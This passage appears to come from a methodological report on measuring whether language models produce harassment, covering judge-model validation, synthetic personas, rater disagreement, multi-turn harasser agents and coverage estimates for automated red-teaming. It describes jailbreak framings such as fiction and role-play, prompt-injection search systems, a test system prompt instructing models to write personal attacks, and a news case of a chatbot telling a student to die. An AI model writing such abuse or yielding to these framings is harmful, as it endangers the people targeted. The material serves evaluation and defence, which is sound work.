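| "Of course, here's a nasty one", followed by a compliment on the tomatoes | In form only | No | Yes | No |
| "Dana, even your tomatoes look bored" | Yes | Mildly | Yes | A little, and more if fifty people post it |
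| A cruel insult that would fit anybody | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

None of these four replies is a refusal, so a judge model that checks only for refusals would mark them all as failures. But the lesson about bullying contains no bullying, and the reply introduced as an insult is actually a compliment. This second case is empty compliance, in which the target model agrees at the start and then gives the user nothing to use. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, by Souly and colleagues, had already addressed this problem in 2024.

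The insult that would fit anybody is harder to classify. The tester supplied Dana's profile to find out whether the target model would write personal abuse, and a generic insult doesn't show that it would. Someone could still send the insult to Dana, so it belongs in the results as non-personal abuse.

A *harassment failure* can be defined as a reply containing text that demeans, threatens or humiliates the persona and that someone could send or post with little editing. The text needn't mention any detail from the profile. The reply counts whether or not the user asked for abuse, because a model that insults Dana when the user wanted a birthday message has failed too. Whether the user asked for abuse is still worth recording separately, since a developer would fix a model that produces abuse unprompted differently from one that complies with requests for it.

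Applying the definition still takes judgement. Readers will disagree about whether the comment about bored tomatoes is demeaning or just a weak joke, so testers also need a severity scale with an example at each level. They should fix the cutoff before the search starts.

The elicited tasks that Brown and colleagues report for harassment include false accusations meant to provoke anger, condescension towards traditional lifestyles, and requests that present the abuse as research material or a therapeutic exercise. False accusations would count as harassment under most definitions. But condescension may be merely rude, and a request for research material can have a good answer, such as a general account of how workplace bullying develops. A total that combines all of these is therefore hard to interpret.

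Testers can keep the decisions apart by giving the judge model less to decide. *AgentHarm* (2024), a set of 110 malicious tasks for AI agents that includes harassment as one of its 11 categories, uses a judge model only to check whether specific, narrow parts of a reply are on topic. A harassment test could ask the judge about each of the four decisions separately and combine the answers with a short program. Testers could then see which decision caused a disputed verdict, and if they changed the definition, they could often recompute the results without running the judge again.

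Asking the judge separate questions doesn't by itself make it accurate. If it gets each of three decisions right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all three right only about 86% of the time.

### How the 300 personas were made

A tester needs a person to describe when checking whether a model will write personal abuse. Brown and colleagues found existing collections of invented profiles either unrealistic or too limited, so they built their own from 2019 data in the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's large household survey. They sampled 10,000 records with attributes such as gender, ethnicity, education, language, age, income, occupation, and whether the person lives in an urban or rural area.

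The testers then weighted the records by iterative proportional fitting. If women make up 48% of the weighted records but 51% of the population, the method multiplies each woman's weight by 51/48 and each man's by 49/52. Correcting the totals for education in the same way then slightly disturbs the totals for gender, so the method cycles through the attributes until the changes are negligible. For this step, the testers sorted ages into only three bands (0–17, 18–64 and 65 or over), so a pool with far too many 19-year-olds could still match the population on age.

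GPT-4o completed a subset of these records, 15 at a time, by adding a name, town, religion, political affiliation, disability status, sexual orientation, profession, hobbies, personality and some online situations. The testers deleted duplicates, and people removed profiles that seemed implausible. The testers generated replacements until they had 300 profiles.

Matching the total for each attribute doesn't make the combinations realistic. In the simplified population below, 20% of people are under 18 and 30% have a degree. The first figure in each cell would be correct if age and education were unrelated, and the figure in brackets is more realistic.

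| | Degree | No degree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 6% (0%) | 14% (20%) | 20% |
| Adult | 24% (30%) | 56% (50%) | 80% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

The totals are identical, but the unrelated version would put 18 children with degrees among 300 personas. Reweighting can't repair this, because it multiplies whole rows and columns. The ratio (6 × 56) / (14 × 24) is 1 before and after the adjustment, while in the realistic population it is 0. For the same reason, reweighting would help preserve realistic combinations if the original sample had them. How realistic the personas are therefore depends largely on whether the testers drew each record's attributes together or one at a time, which they don't specify in their description.

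Human reviewers can catch a profile such as a child with a degree, but removing these profiles changes the overall proportions. If reviewers reject all of them and the replacements come from the same pool, the share of children falls from 20% to 15%, and the share of people with degrees from 30% to about 26%. The census also includes children under five, who are about 6% of the American population and would make up 18 of the 300 personas. A sensible reviewer would reject a two-year-old as a target of online harassment, and the ages would then no longer match the census.

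The final 300 personas may not match the totals for other reasons too. The weights apply to the 10,000 records, and a plain random draw would ignore them. A weighted draw would be better, but still subject to chance. For example, a group that makes up 1% of the population should have three personas, but about one in twenty draws would include none. A table comparing the finished personas with the census would resolve the doubt and take a few minutes to produce.

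The three personas that Brown and colleagues print suggest that some oddities remained after the review. One is a rural resident of Savannah, Georgia, a city of nearly 150,000 people. The first stage set the state and the rural label, and GPT-4o then picked Savannah, which contradicts the label. Both adults have incomes of about $15,000, which may be a coincidence, but someone should check the incomes of the other 297 personas.

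The personas are adequate for showing that a model can write a cruel message, because the message is cruel even if the person is implausible. They are weaker evidence for comparing groups. GPT-4o supplied religion, disability, sexual orientation and politics, which are all common grounds for harassment, without any census totals to match. The testers also told it to make names fit ethnicity, and hobbies fit the rest of the profile. If the target model writes harsher messages about one ethnic group, the cause might be the hobbies or personalities that GPT-4o tends to give that group.

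A tester can separate these explanations by copying a persona, changing one attribute and running the same request on both personas. If the verdicts differ in 20 of 100 such pairs, and the same group gets the worse reply in 15 of those 20, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge

In the harassment test, Mixtral-8x22B was the profiler and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge. The first version of the paper lists GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mixtral itself as targets. Brown and colleagues calibrated each judge's prompt on questions from the seed dataset, after deliberately adding small errors to them. This helps a judge detect faulty questions, but detecting abusive replies is a different task. Target models also differ in how they write, so Chouldechova and colleagues' warning about judges whose errors vary between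 targets applies here. For example, a judge that detects crude abuse from one model may miss a politely worded but contemptuous reply from another.

The published criterion for harassment is a single line about eliciting "cyberharassing messages from a target model" given a persona. It describes the test's purpose but gives a judge no rule for separating teasing from harassment. The later version of the paper cites an appendix for examples of the full rubrics, but the harassment part of that appendix has a broken cross-reference and a system prompt (standing instructions given to a model before the user's first message) and no scoring rubric. The paper also doesn't report how often Claude agreed with human raters about harassment.

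It is unclear which model received the system prompt, which contains instructions to produce malicious personal attacks, with examples. The heading assigns the prompt to the target model, but the description underneath gives the recipient as "the system or attacker model". If the target model received it, a failure means that the model followed explicit instructions to bully someone, from a person able to set its system prompt. If only the profiler received it, a failure means that the target complied with a user's request. Both are worth testing, but a developer would respond to them differently.

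Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the judge, is also one of the models compared in the later version's harassment results. As with the self-check, it may make the same mistake twice, here by missing the spite in its own remarks both when writing them and when judging them, which could make it look safer than the other models. Having a second judge from another developer, or people, check Claude's replies would show whether this happened.

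Some of the replies that Claude marked are very likely abusive, and readers could confirm this by looking at them. The failure count is less useful because nobody outside the project can tell what the judge counted as a failure or how often it was wrong.

### Testing a judge against people

Validation begins with people labelling replies using the written definition, without knowing the judge's verdict or which model wrote the reply. The sample should include replies from every target model and in every language tested. Brown and colleagues include language among the personas' attributes, and they had already found Claude 3.5 Sonnet unreliable on politeness in Chinese. Checking only English replies would therefore leave a known weakness untested.

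A random sample may contain few of the difficult cases, so testers should add some controls.

| Control | Expected verdict | Mistake it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Someone quotes abuse they received and asks for help reporting it | Not a failure | Reacting to the quoted words |
| Two friends tease each other and both enjoy it | Not a failure | Ignoring the relationship |
| A harsh but specific review of somebody's work | Borderline, for the raters to decide | Treating criticism as abuse |
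| A courteous note telling someone that the whole group would prefer them to leave | Failure | Relying on rude words |
| A promise to write an insult, followed by nothing usable | Not a failure | Crediting empty compliance |

The results should include the error rates in both directions, because false positives and missed failures can nearly cancel out in the total. For example, a judge model might mark 120 of 1,000 replies as harassment. Raters check 100 of the 120 and confirm 80, which suggests 96 real failures among those marked. They also check 100 of the other 880 replies and find 4 failures, which suggests another 35. The target model has therefore produced about 131 failures, and the measured rate of 12% is close to the real rate of about 13%. But the judge found only about 73% of the failures, and about a fifth of the replies it marked were not harassment.

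The estimate of 35 missed failures is also very uncertain. Finding 4 in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 1% to 10%, or 10 to 87 missed failures. Raters should spend more of their time on the unmarked replies, even though they usually want to read the marked ones, which are more interesting. If the judge gives a score and not just a label, raters can concentrate on replies just below the cutoff, as long as the estimate corrects for this uneven sampling.

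A more recent paper, *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* (Padhi, Lu and colleagues, 2025), compared a judge model with three human reviewers on a fairly large sample of 480 conversations. The researchers generated conversations between an invented harasser and victim, based on real posts from Twitter and Instagram. The judge, built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, rated its agreement with four statements about each conversation from −2 to +2.

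The judge generally rated the harassment as less severe than the people did. It sometimes classified a conversation as harassment but rated it as not severe. Its average severity ratings for the six sets of conversations ranged from about 0 to 0.8, while its averages for the other statements, such as whether the conversation resembled harassment on social media, were between 1.8 and 2. A test that used this judge with a severity cutoff would probably miss replies that people consider serious.

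Padhi and colleagues merged the five points of the scale into negative, neutral and positive before calculating agreement. This treats mild and strong agreement as the same answer, so the resulting figure can't support a cutoff between them. Chance agreement is also likely to be high on the statements that nearly always get a high rating, so a measure such as Cohen's kappa would be more informative.

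A co-author also rated the judge's reasoning for 200 of its labels, giving it an average of 8.12 out of 10. That rating is encouraging, but a judge can explain a wrong label persuasively. A better check would be to have someone label each conversation before reading the judge's explanation.

### When the raters disagree

People won't agree on every reply, and this limits how well any judge can do. If 40% of people would call a borderline message abusive, a panel of three raters will call it abusive by majority vote about 35% of the time, and two separate panels will reach different verdicts about 46% of the time. A judge model that disagrees with one panel about this message hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and retraining it to match that panel would partly fit it to the chance of which raters were on the panel.

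Raters sometimes disagree because only one of them recognises a coded insult, and the others will often change their votes once that person explains it. Testers should have raters label alone, then discuss and relabel, and should keep both sets of labels. Disagreements that remain after discussion are more likely to reflect different views of what is acceptable.

The choice of raters can decide the result. Padhi and colleagues note that online harassment falls disproportionately on women, people of colour, people with disabilities and other marginalised groups. Suppose 60% of a targeted group and 20% of everyone else find a message abusive, and the group makes up a tenth of the raters. Then 24% of all raters will call the message abusive. A panel of five from this pool, deciding by majority vote, would clear it 91% of the time, even though most of the targeted group find it abusive.

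Recruiting more people from the group solves this only if the testers also report their ratings separately. The relevant group depends on which attribute the message attacks. If the persona is an elderly Muslim man with a disability, a message about his age should be rated by older people, whatever their religion. Ten raters from each group are too few to establish a difference on one message. With rates of 60% and 20%, the measured difference between two groups of that size could easily fall anywhere from zero to 80 points. A comparison needs more raters, and enough messages to show that the difference isn't limited to one of them.

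Whose view should count depends on what is being judged. People who resemble the person a message describes have the most relevant experience for judging whether it would hurt that person. If the test is meant to show whether a reply breaks a developer's rules, raters trained on those rules may be the right choice, even if they find the rules too strict or too lax. A test can measure both with two sets of labels, scored separately because a single average would measure neither.

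For borderline messages, publishing the share of raters who objected is more informative than publishing a yes-or-no label. The tester can then report the number of failures both when a majority must object and when a quarter is enough. If two target models swap ranks between these cutoffs, the comparison depends on a choice about values, and improving the judge will not remove that dependence.

### How OpenAI's system card measures safety

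The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is OpenAI's published safety report on that model. It describes Production Benchmarks, a set of tests made from conversations that represent difficult cases in real use. The main measure is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's reply and actions don't break OpenAI's policies. For its standard tests of disallowed content, OpenAI also uses an automatic scorer that checks whether the output is "not_unsafe".

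A safe completion needn't be a refusal, so in the example of Dana, the lesson on bullying and the compliment on her tomatoes would presumably both pass. But the rate combines the separate decisions into one verdict, so a score of 90% for harassment wouldn't show whether the other 10% were vicious personal attacks or mild rudeness.

OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models weren't handling well, and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. That selection also affects comparisons between models. If two models each responded badly to a tenth of requests, independently of each other, a test made entirely of the older model's failures would give the older model 0% and the newer one 90%, although neither is safer. The real benchmark is probably less extreme. OpenAI similarly expected lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on its jailbreak tests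 because attackers had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models.

The card reports that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol across the safety evaluations. In a separate test of requests that combine images and text, the score for hate fell, but not by a statistically significant amount. This can mean that nothing changed or that the test had too few cases to detect a change. A confidence interval would help distinguish the two.

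Some of the most impressive figures in the card don't measure harassment. Astra's robustness of 99.79%, up from 96.23%, is for indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. The fixed set of jailbreak prompts covers biological, violence and cybersecurity risks. A model could do very well on these tests and still write a spiteful message about a classmate.

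OpenAI runs the Production Benchmarks without the safeguards its products add around the model, so a failure there may never reach a user. The scores also depend on policies, graders and datasets that change over time. OpenAI advises against comparing new scores directly with those in earlier cards unless the new table repeats the earlier scores. Tracking harassment scores over several years would require testing every model with the same cases and the same judge.

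The company also measures how often its models refuse harmless requests. A harassment test needs the same measurement, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score even though it would also refuse to help a victim write to the platform's moderators.

### Harassment over several turns

Harassers usually send more than one message, so Padhi and colleagues had one AI agent play a harasser and another a victim for up to ten turns. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old. A judge model classified each turn as one of eight kinds of harassment or as a refusal.

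Even in the baseline, the harasser agent was assigned its role and given the explicit goal of harassing the victim. The results therefore measure how readily the models play an assigned harasser, and can't show how often an ordinary conversation becomes abusive. The baseline success rate was 39.4% for Gemini and 63.8% for Llama. The paper's abstract gives 98.46% as Gemini's rate without fine-tuning (further training on harassment), but that figure comes from a run with added planning instructions. Fine-tuning appears to add less than one percentage point over that run, but about 60 points over the baseline.

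The turn-by-turn results are the best reason to test whole conversations. The figures below are the shares of turns containing insults in runs where the agents had an abusive history or planning instructions.

| Model | First turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 41% | 13% |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 42% | 68% |
| Gemini, original | 48% | 73% |
| Gemini, fine-tuned | 37% | 42% |

A test that stopped after one turn would find little difference between the four. By the fifth turn, the original Gemini model was insulting the victim more than five times as often as the original Llama model. These figures are approximate. The trend lines in the accompanying chart are fitted only to the two turns with the highest averages. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the rates for each turn are better evidence of a trend.

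To interpret such figures, a reader also needs to know how conversations that end early are counted. If they count as harmless in later turns, the insult rate can fall simply because fewer conversations are still going. If they are excluded, the rate can rise because only the most hostile conversations remain.

The success and refusal rates also need careful interpretation. With an abusive history, Gemini had a success rate of 99.6% and a refusal rate of 8.0%. If both are shares of conversations, at least 7.5% of the conversations contained both harassment and a refusal. In the baseline, the two rates add up to 64%, so more than a third of the conversations contained neither. Those conversations could consist of harmless replies or of replies that the judge failed to label.

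The judge is also more likely to make a mistake somewhere in a longer conversation. Suppose it wrongly flags 3% of harmless turns, and one flagged turn is enough to count the whole conversation as a failure. With ten turns and independent errors, 26% of completely harmless conversations would count as failures. A judge accurate enough for single replies may therefore be too error-prone for conversations, so raters should check its verdicts on whole conversations as well as on separate turns.

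More turns also give the attacker more tries. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a test of agent security, attacks succeeded in 0–1% of cases when only the first turn counted, and in 8.3–19.0% when the attacker had 15 rounds. But the defending model had no memory of earlier rounds. If each try had an independent 1% chance of success, 15 tries would produce at least one success 14% of the time, which is within the reported range. To show that a conversation makes a model more likely to produce harassment, a tester should compare the success rate over ten connected turns with the rate over ten separate first messages.

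The choice of measure can also change which conversation looks worse. *I Want to Break Free!* (2024) had language models play a prison guard and a prisoner, and scored each message with OpenAI's harassment classifier. It reports both the share of messages classed as harassment and the average score. For example, one conversation might have one message scoring 0.9 and nine scoring 0, while another has ten scoring 0.4. With a cutoff of 0.5, the first has 10% harassing messages and the second has none, but the second has the higher average (0.40 against 0.09). The share could therefore miss a persistent, low-level campaign entirely. In the study, the overall level of harassment depended mainly on the guard, so a total for both speakers would hide who was responsible.

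Padhi and colleagues also describe the attacked agents as having human-like profiles, such as narcissism. They base this on people's yes-or-no answers about samples of the agents' behaviour. The reported shares for one version of Llama, including 0.941, 0.882 and 0.471, match 16, 15 and 8 out of 17. If there were only 17 cases, the 94% for seeking prestige has a 95% interval of roughly 73% to 99%. Several behaviours in the table of statistically significant results have a p-value of 1, which means no evidence of a difference. Since the agent had instructions to play a harasser, its behaviour is weak evidence of any lasting trait in the model.

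Flooding, one of the eight kinds of harassment, means sending so many messages that the victim can't keep up or reply. The reported rates for it are mostly below 1%. A judge that labels each turn separately can't easily recognise flooding, because each message may be harmless on its own. To identify it, both the judge and the human raters need the whole conversation, with the time and sender of every message.

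## Measuring coverage

Testers can only estimate coverage through proxies. The easiest proxy to report is the number of failures found, but many genuine failures can still come from one small part of the domain.

### What "hundreds" counts

Brown and colleagues claim that their method elicited hundreds of tasks, while Self-Challenge produced eight descriptions. They call those eight very high-level and give "complex counting", for GPT-4, as an example. The comparison shows that task elicitation produces finer descriptions, but it doesn't show that the method finds more failures. Anyone could split "complex counting" into counting letters, counting words and counting the days between two dates without finding a new mistake.

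The total must also combine many searches, because a single run can't produce hundreds of descriptions. One run yields about 50 questions, and dataset featurization starts with at most as many candidate descriptions as questions. The published tables list about ten top-ranked tasks for each of six domains, with a column for each of five models. That makes about 60 descriptions, or up to 300 if a task is counted once for each model it fits.

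The table for HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, shows how much the descriptions can overlap. Seven of the ten top-ranked tasks put the request in a fictional or creative frame, and two of those seven differ only in their first word ("presents" versus "frames"). The remaining three tasks involve role-play, a supposed professional duty, and wording that assumes the model will agree. A reader could reasonably count four weaknesses here, or three if role-play is a kind of fiction.

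The novelty ranking may add to the repetition. Near-duplicate descriptions should fit the same models, so they should get similar novelty scores and appear close together. Descriptions of one surprising weakness could then fill most of the top ten.

The legal table has a milder form of the same problem, with separate entries for "multiple time references" and "precise temporal references". The harassment table has few near-duplicates, but one question can fit several of its tasks. For example, a question might present bullying as therapy, include a false accusation and mock the persona's politics. Counting it under all three tasks would record one failure three times.

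The right unit to count depends on how the count will be used. A developer would probably want to know how many separate repairs the model needs. If training the model on examples of one description also removes the failures under another, the two descriptions cover the same weakness. Testers who can't retrain the model can at least publish a table showing which questions fit which descriptions. If one description fits 35 of 50 failures, and nine others fit mostly the same 35, the other nine add very little coverage.

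### Distance between questions

A common proxy for coverage is the average distance between the questions' embeddings, the lists of numbers that the diversity filter compares. The distance between two questions is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and the average over all pairs measures how spread out the set is. A very low average is good evidence that the questions are nearly copies of each other, but a high average is harder to interpret, as two invented lists of 50 failures show.

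| List of 50 failures | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 25 copies, with a distance of 0.8 between the groups | 0.41 | 2.0 |
| 50 different failures, each at a distance of 0.4 from all the others | 0.40 | 9.0 |

By mean distance, the list with only two kinds of failure looks slightly more varied. The Vendi score is better here because it estimates an effective number of different texts. It runs from 1, when all n texts are identical, to n, when they have nothing in common. The formula is

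VS = exp( −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of pairwise similarities after dividing every entry by n.

Both measures can count a change of subject as a new kind of failure. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compare systems that attack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read. Before measuring distance, they replace the attack's goal, and any names and addresses in it, with placeholders. A harassment test needs the same precaution, because the names, towns and hobbies of 300 personas could increase the measured distance between messages that contain the same insult. Placeholders such as "[religion]" and "[hobby]" would remove these details but still show which attribute the message attacks.

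The choice of embedding model also affects measured variety. With one model, AUTOPI's successful attacks and those of PIMiner, an earlier system, both had a Vendi score of 9.7. With another, PIMiner's scored 13.9 and AUTOPI's scored at most 11.8. A claim of greater variety is weak evidence of wider coverage if it depends on the embedding model.

In task elicitation, the diversity filter removes near-copies using a threshold that Brown and colleagues set by hand, so the distances among the surviving questions partly depend on that threshold. Distances among all the proposed questions would show more about how widely the profiler itself searches.

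Training a question writer to succeed more often doesn't necessarily make it find a wider range of attacks. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model's success rate on the kinds of attack it had trained for rose from 34% to 85%, but its successful attacks were slightly less diverse on average than the untrained model's, as measured by mean cosine similarity. The loss of variety was much milder than in the DeepMind experiment, where most questions ended up containing the word "invisible". Success and variety don't always trade off, since among the trained models, the more successful ones also produced the more diverse attacks.

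Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for diversity. In one set-up, the model's attacks became more varied, and it succeeded more often with kinds of attack absent from its training. In another, training collapsed and the model's attacks rarely worked. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

A question writer could also earn that reward with attacks that are all alike, because the reward measures their distance from a fixed set written by the untrained model, not from each other. The same embedding model calculated the reward and measured the final diversity, so training may have improved the diversity score more than the actual variety of attacks. When Padmakumar and colleagues read the attacks, they could not identify any extra features that the diversity reward had produced.

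### Number of clusters

Clustering turns distances into a count of groups, which is easier to report. But someone has to decide how similar two questions must be to share a group, and this choice can largely determine the count. A loose setting might sort the same 50 failures into 6 groups and a strict one into 30.

A group count is useful if it changes little under reasonable changes to the settings. Testers can vary the threshold, leave out a random fifth of the failures, and see which groups reappear. They should also report how many failures belong to no group, because the groups can seem well defined only because the clustering left out half the failures. Someone still has to read the groups, since an embedding model may cluster failures by subject even when they share a type of mistake.

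### Share of a fixed taxonomy

To estimate coverage, testers use a taxonomy to divide the domain into categories before the search begins, then measure the share of categories in which the search finds at least one failure. Rewording prompts does little to raise this share, and the categories with no failures show where to look next.

Elicited tasks can't serve as the taxonomy for the search that produced them, because each one describes failures the search found and coverage would always be 100%. For harassment, testers might instead combine the eight kinds of harassment that Padhi and colleagues use with four languages and five grounds for abuse, such as religion or disability, which gives 160 categories. A run of 50 questions, each in one category, could cover at most 31% of them, even if the target model failed every time.

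The share of categories filled doesn't measure how often failures occur, because one failure is enough to fill a category. A category may be empty because the target model is robust there, the search never tried it, or the test is faulty. In Padmakumar and colleagues' work, some kinds of attack had a success rate of zero because the process that prepared the instructions had changed the goal, so the attacks aimed at one behaviour while the detector checked for another. Testers should therefore publish the number of attempts and confirmed failures for each category.

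A longer list usually fills more categories, so a fair comparison needs equal numbers of failures. Suppose search A finds 100 failures of ten types, with 82 of one type and two of each of the other nine. Search B finds only 20 failures, but they include eight types. To compare the two, take every possible sample of 20 from A's list and average the number of types. If type i occurs nᵢ times among n failures, the average for samples of size k is

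Σ [ 1 − C(n − nᵢ, k) / C(n, k) ],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The common type is always present in a sample of 20. Each rare type has a 36% chance, so A averages 1 + 9 × 0.36, or about 4.3 types, against eight for B. Search A may still be more useful to someone who can afford a long run, but its ten types don't show that it searches more widely.

Damianakis and Psounis apply this rule to AUTOPI. In one benchmark, its successful attacks covered 31 of 34 techniques, while PIMiner's covered 22. In samples of 98 successes each, AUTOPI covered an average of 22.9 techniques and PIMiner 20.4. Much of AUTOPI's original lead came from techniques that rarely succeeded, which small samples tend to miss. The lead didn't come from having more successes, since PIMiner had more overall.

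Labeling can distort a coverage comparison even when both methods have the same number of successful attacks. On a second benchmark, with eight successes each, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques on average and AUTOPI 8.8, but a PIMiner attack carried about five technique labels and an AUTOPI attack fewer than two. If a harassment message can count as an insult, a threat and a false accusation at once, a search that writes long messages has the same advantage.

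AUTOPI's coverage score may also be partly circular. AUTOPI writes an attack for each of the 132 subtypes in a taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis devised, and the score uses the same taxonomy, so a high score could partly reflect the instructions given to the search. To limit this problem, they have a language model label each successful attack from its text alone, without the name of the attacking system or the intended subtype. The labels matched the intended subtype for 73% of the successes from this part of the search. They also compare the attacks by embedding distance, which uses no taxonomy, and AUTOPI's lead was less clear on that measure.

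Blind labels prevent AUTOPI from being credited with techniques it targeted but didn't use. However, it still benefits from searching the same categories it is scored on. A stricter test would score the attacks on a taxonomy that someone else wrote and that the search had never used. The same applies to any harassment search whose profiler receives the scoring categories in its prompt.

### Growth with more questions

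If a search is running out of new failures, further questions should add fewer and fewer new types. Brown and colleagues plot a related measure, "adaptive wins", over the 160 questions of their politeness run. The measure combines difficulty with diversity, and its curve rises smoothly.

The result is encouraging for a run three times the usual length, but it covers only the politeness domain. With four languages, 160 examples come to about 40 per language. Harassment and forecasting could run out of new questions sooner or much later. The combined measure could also keep rising because later questions are harder, even if less varied.

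Interpreting the curve as evidence of variety requires knowing how often the diversity filter rejected proposals. If it rejected 20% of proposals at the start of the run and 80% at the end, the profiler was running out of new questions, even though the accepted ones still looked diverse. The first version of the paper reports a constant rejection rate for the judge model, but that rate mainly reflects whether the questions are correct.

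A coverage curve can flatten because no other techniques work or because the search has stopped producing new ones. When AUTOPI only rewrote one existing attack, its successes covered 20 techniques within 100 attempts per test case, and about 500 further attempts added none. Against the same target and benchmark, a search that worked through the taxonomy reached 24 techniques by 100 attempts and 31 by 529. The first curve flattened because the search had stopped producing new techniques, while at least 11 more still worked.

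### Estimating what the search has yet to find

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses the types that occur once to estimate how much is still unseen. Suppose a search returns 50 genuine failures, and readers sort them into 21 types. Twelve types occur once, five occur twice, two occur three times, and two occur eleven times. The estimated chance that the next failure belongs to a new type is

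N₁ / n = 12 / 50 = 24%,

where N₁ is the number of types that occur once and n is the number of failures.

This works because a failure whose type occurs only once among the 50 would have been a new type if the search had found it last. This is true of 12 of the 50, so about 24% of further failures from the same search should be of new types, although the share will fall as the search finds more of them. The estimate is rough with only 50 failures, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 41%.

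The other 76% is coverage weighted by how often the search finds each type, so it doesn't mean that the search has found 76% of all types. An estimator by Anne Chao gives a rough minimum for the number of unseen types, N₁² / (2N₂), where N₁ is the number of types that occur once and N₂ the number that occur twice. Here it is 144 / 10, or about 14, so the 21 known types would be at most about 60% of the total.

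Both estimates depend on how readers sort the failures. For example, if each of the ten HarmBench descriptions is treated as one failure and all ten count as different types, every type occurs once, and the estimated chance of a new type is 100%. If the seven fictional and creative frames count as one type, only three types occur once, and the estimate is 30%. Neither figure is a real estimate for HarmBench, because a top ten is not a random sample. At least two people should sort the failures independently, and testers should report the estimate from each person's sorting.

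A more serious problem is that Good–Turing assumes independent draws from a fixed source. In an adaptive search, the failures already found influence the next questions, which can make the estimate too high or too low.

Suppose a search finds 30 failures, including 15 types that occur once. The estimate is 15/30, or 50%. If the profiler writes one successful variant of every failure, as happens with the 30 close variants in the forecasting set, no type occurs only once and the estimate falls to zero, even though the search has found no new types.

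A diversity filter has the opposite effect. If it removes every repeat, each remaining failure is the only one of its type, so the estimate stays at 100% even when the profiler keeps proposing the same few ideas. Testers should therefore count types before the filter removes near-copies, which is another reason to save the rejected questions.

One remedy is to stop the search from adapting. The testers fix the prompt and the pool of examples, generate a new batch of questions without feeding any results back, and calculate the estimate from the failures in that batch. The result estimates how likely the search is to find a new type of failure in its final state, but not what it would find if it kept adapting.

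Testers who want to keep the adaptation can repeat the whole search several times and compare the runs. Suppose ten separate runs find 40 types of failure between them, and 15 of these types appear in only one run. Each run contributes an average of 1.5 types that no other run found, so an eleventh run should find about 1.5 new ones. The questions within a run can influence each other to any extent, provided that the runs don't share results. Ten runs would still take fairly little compute, although someone has to check and sort the failures.

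Neither remedy can detect failures that the search cannot find. If the seed dataset, prompt and judge model exclude some kind of harassment, the estimated chance of finding a new type can fall to zero even though the search has produced no examples of that kind.

### How prompts steer the search

After the first forecasting round, Brown and colleagues add instructions to the profiler's prompt that ask for very difficult questions "involving technologies such as AGI, quantum computing, genetic engineering, etc." These technologies then appear in the reported findings, including the claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet over-associates quantum computing with AGI. In the first version of the paper, the share of questions on technology and AI stays high throughout a search, while the shares for sports and for politics and economics fall.

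How often a subject appears among the failures depends on how many of the profiler's questions concern it. If 80% of the questions concern technology, and the target model fails 30% of the questions on every subject, 80% of the failures will concern technology. That share comes from the choice of questions and doesn't show that the target model is weaker on technology. The failures may still be real, because a set of forecasts that breaks the rules of probability does so no matter who chose the subject.

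Other instructions also affect the mix. The prompt uses the link between individual and national sports results as an example, then forbids the profiler to reuse it as a hypothesis, which may help explain the fall in sports questions. It also includes an imaginary $1 million fine for obvious hypotheses such as "The model is bad at conditional dependencies". The fine is reasonable because vague hypotheses give little guidance for writing questions. But if the target model really is bad at conditional forecasts in general, the fine rules out the most accurate description. The search will then return many narrow ones, which will raise the count of elicited tasks.

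Examples can steer a search as strongly as instructions. If most of the successful attacks that guided the HarmBench search used fiction, the seven fictional and creative tasks may partly reflect those examples. Comparing the share of fictional frames in the examples with the share in the new attacks would test this.

The harassment personas also affect coverage. They have no field for physical appearance, a common subject of bullying, and no stated relationship with the harasser, such as a former partner or a classmate. The profiler could invent these details, but nothing in the test specifically prompts it to. Finding no failures about appearance would therefore be weak evidence that the target model handles such requests well.

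A rerun of the forecasting search could measure the effect of the named technologies. Testers would keep the target model, the profiler and the seed questions, and use three versions of the later prompt:

- the original
- one without the sentence that names the technologies
- one that names different technologies, such as fusion power, deep-sea mining and self-driving ships.

Each run should stop after 100 question triples. Stopping after 30 successes, as in the original method, would make it harder to compare failure rates. With five fresh runs per version and five forecasts per question, the target model would have to give 22,500 answers.

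If AGI, quantum computing and genetic engineering nearly disappear when the prompt stops naming them, the instruction was the main reason they were common. If they remain common, the cause could be the profiler's tendencies or the seed questions, so the testers should also report how often each subject appears in the seed dataset. The prompt version that names other technologies would show whether almost any unfamiliar technology produces similar failures.

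Finding out whether the target model is unusually weak on AGI requires a different test, with the same number of triples on each subject. The triples should have similar wording and involve events of similar likelihood, because the violation score is sensitive to improbable events. If the model fails 50% of 40 AGI triples and 20% of 40 triples on other subjects, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it can't be explained by how heavily the profiler sampled each subject.

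### Testing coverage against known incidents

Known incidents provide a check from outside the search. Testers can ask whether their method would have found something that has already gone wrong.

Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 news report by Alex Clark and Melissa Mahtani as one reason for concern about chatbots. The report describes a threatening message in which Google's chatbot told a student to die. The student had been asking questions for homework and had not asked for abuse.

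The persona test almost certainly could not have found this failure, because the victim was the user and nobody was trying to obtain abuse. A sensible definition of a harassment failure covers the message, and a judge model would probably flag it, but the search would never create the conversation that led to it.

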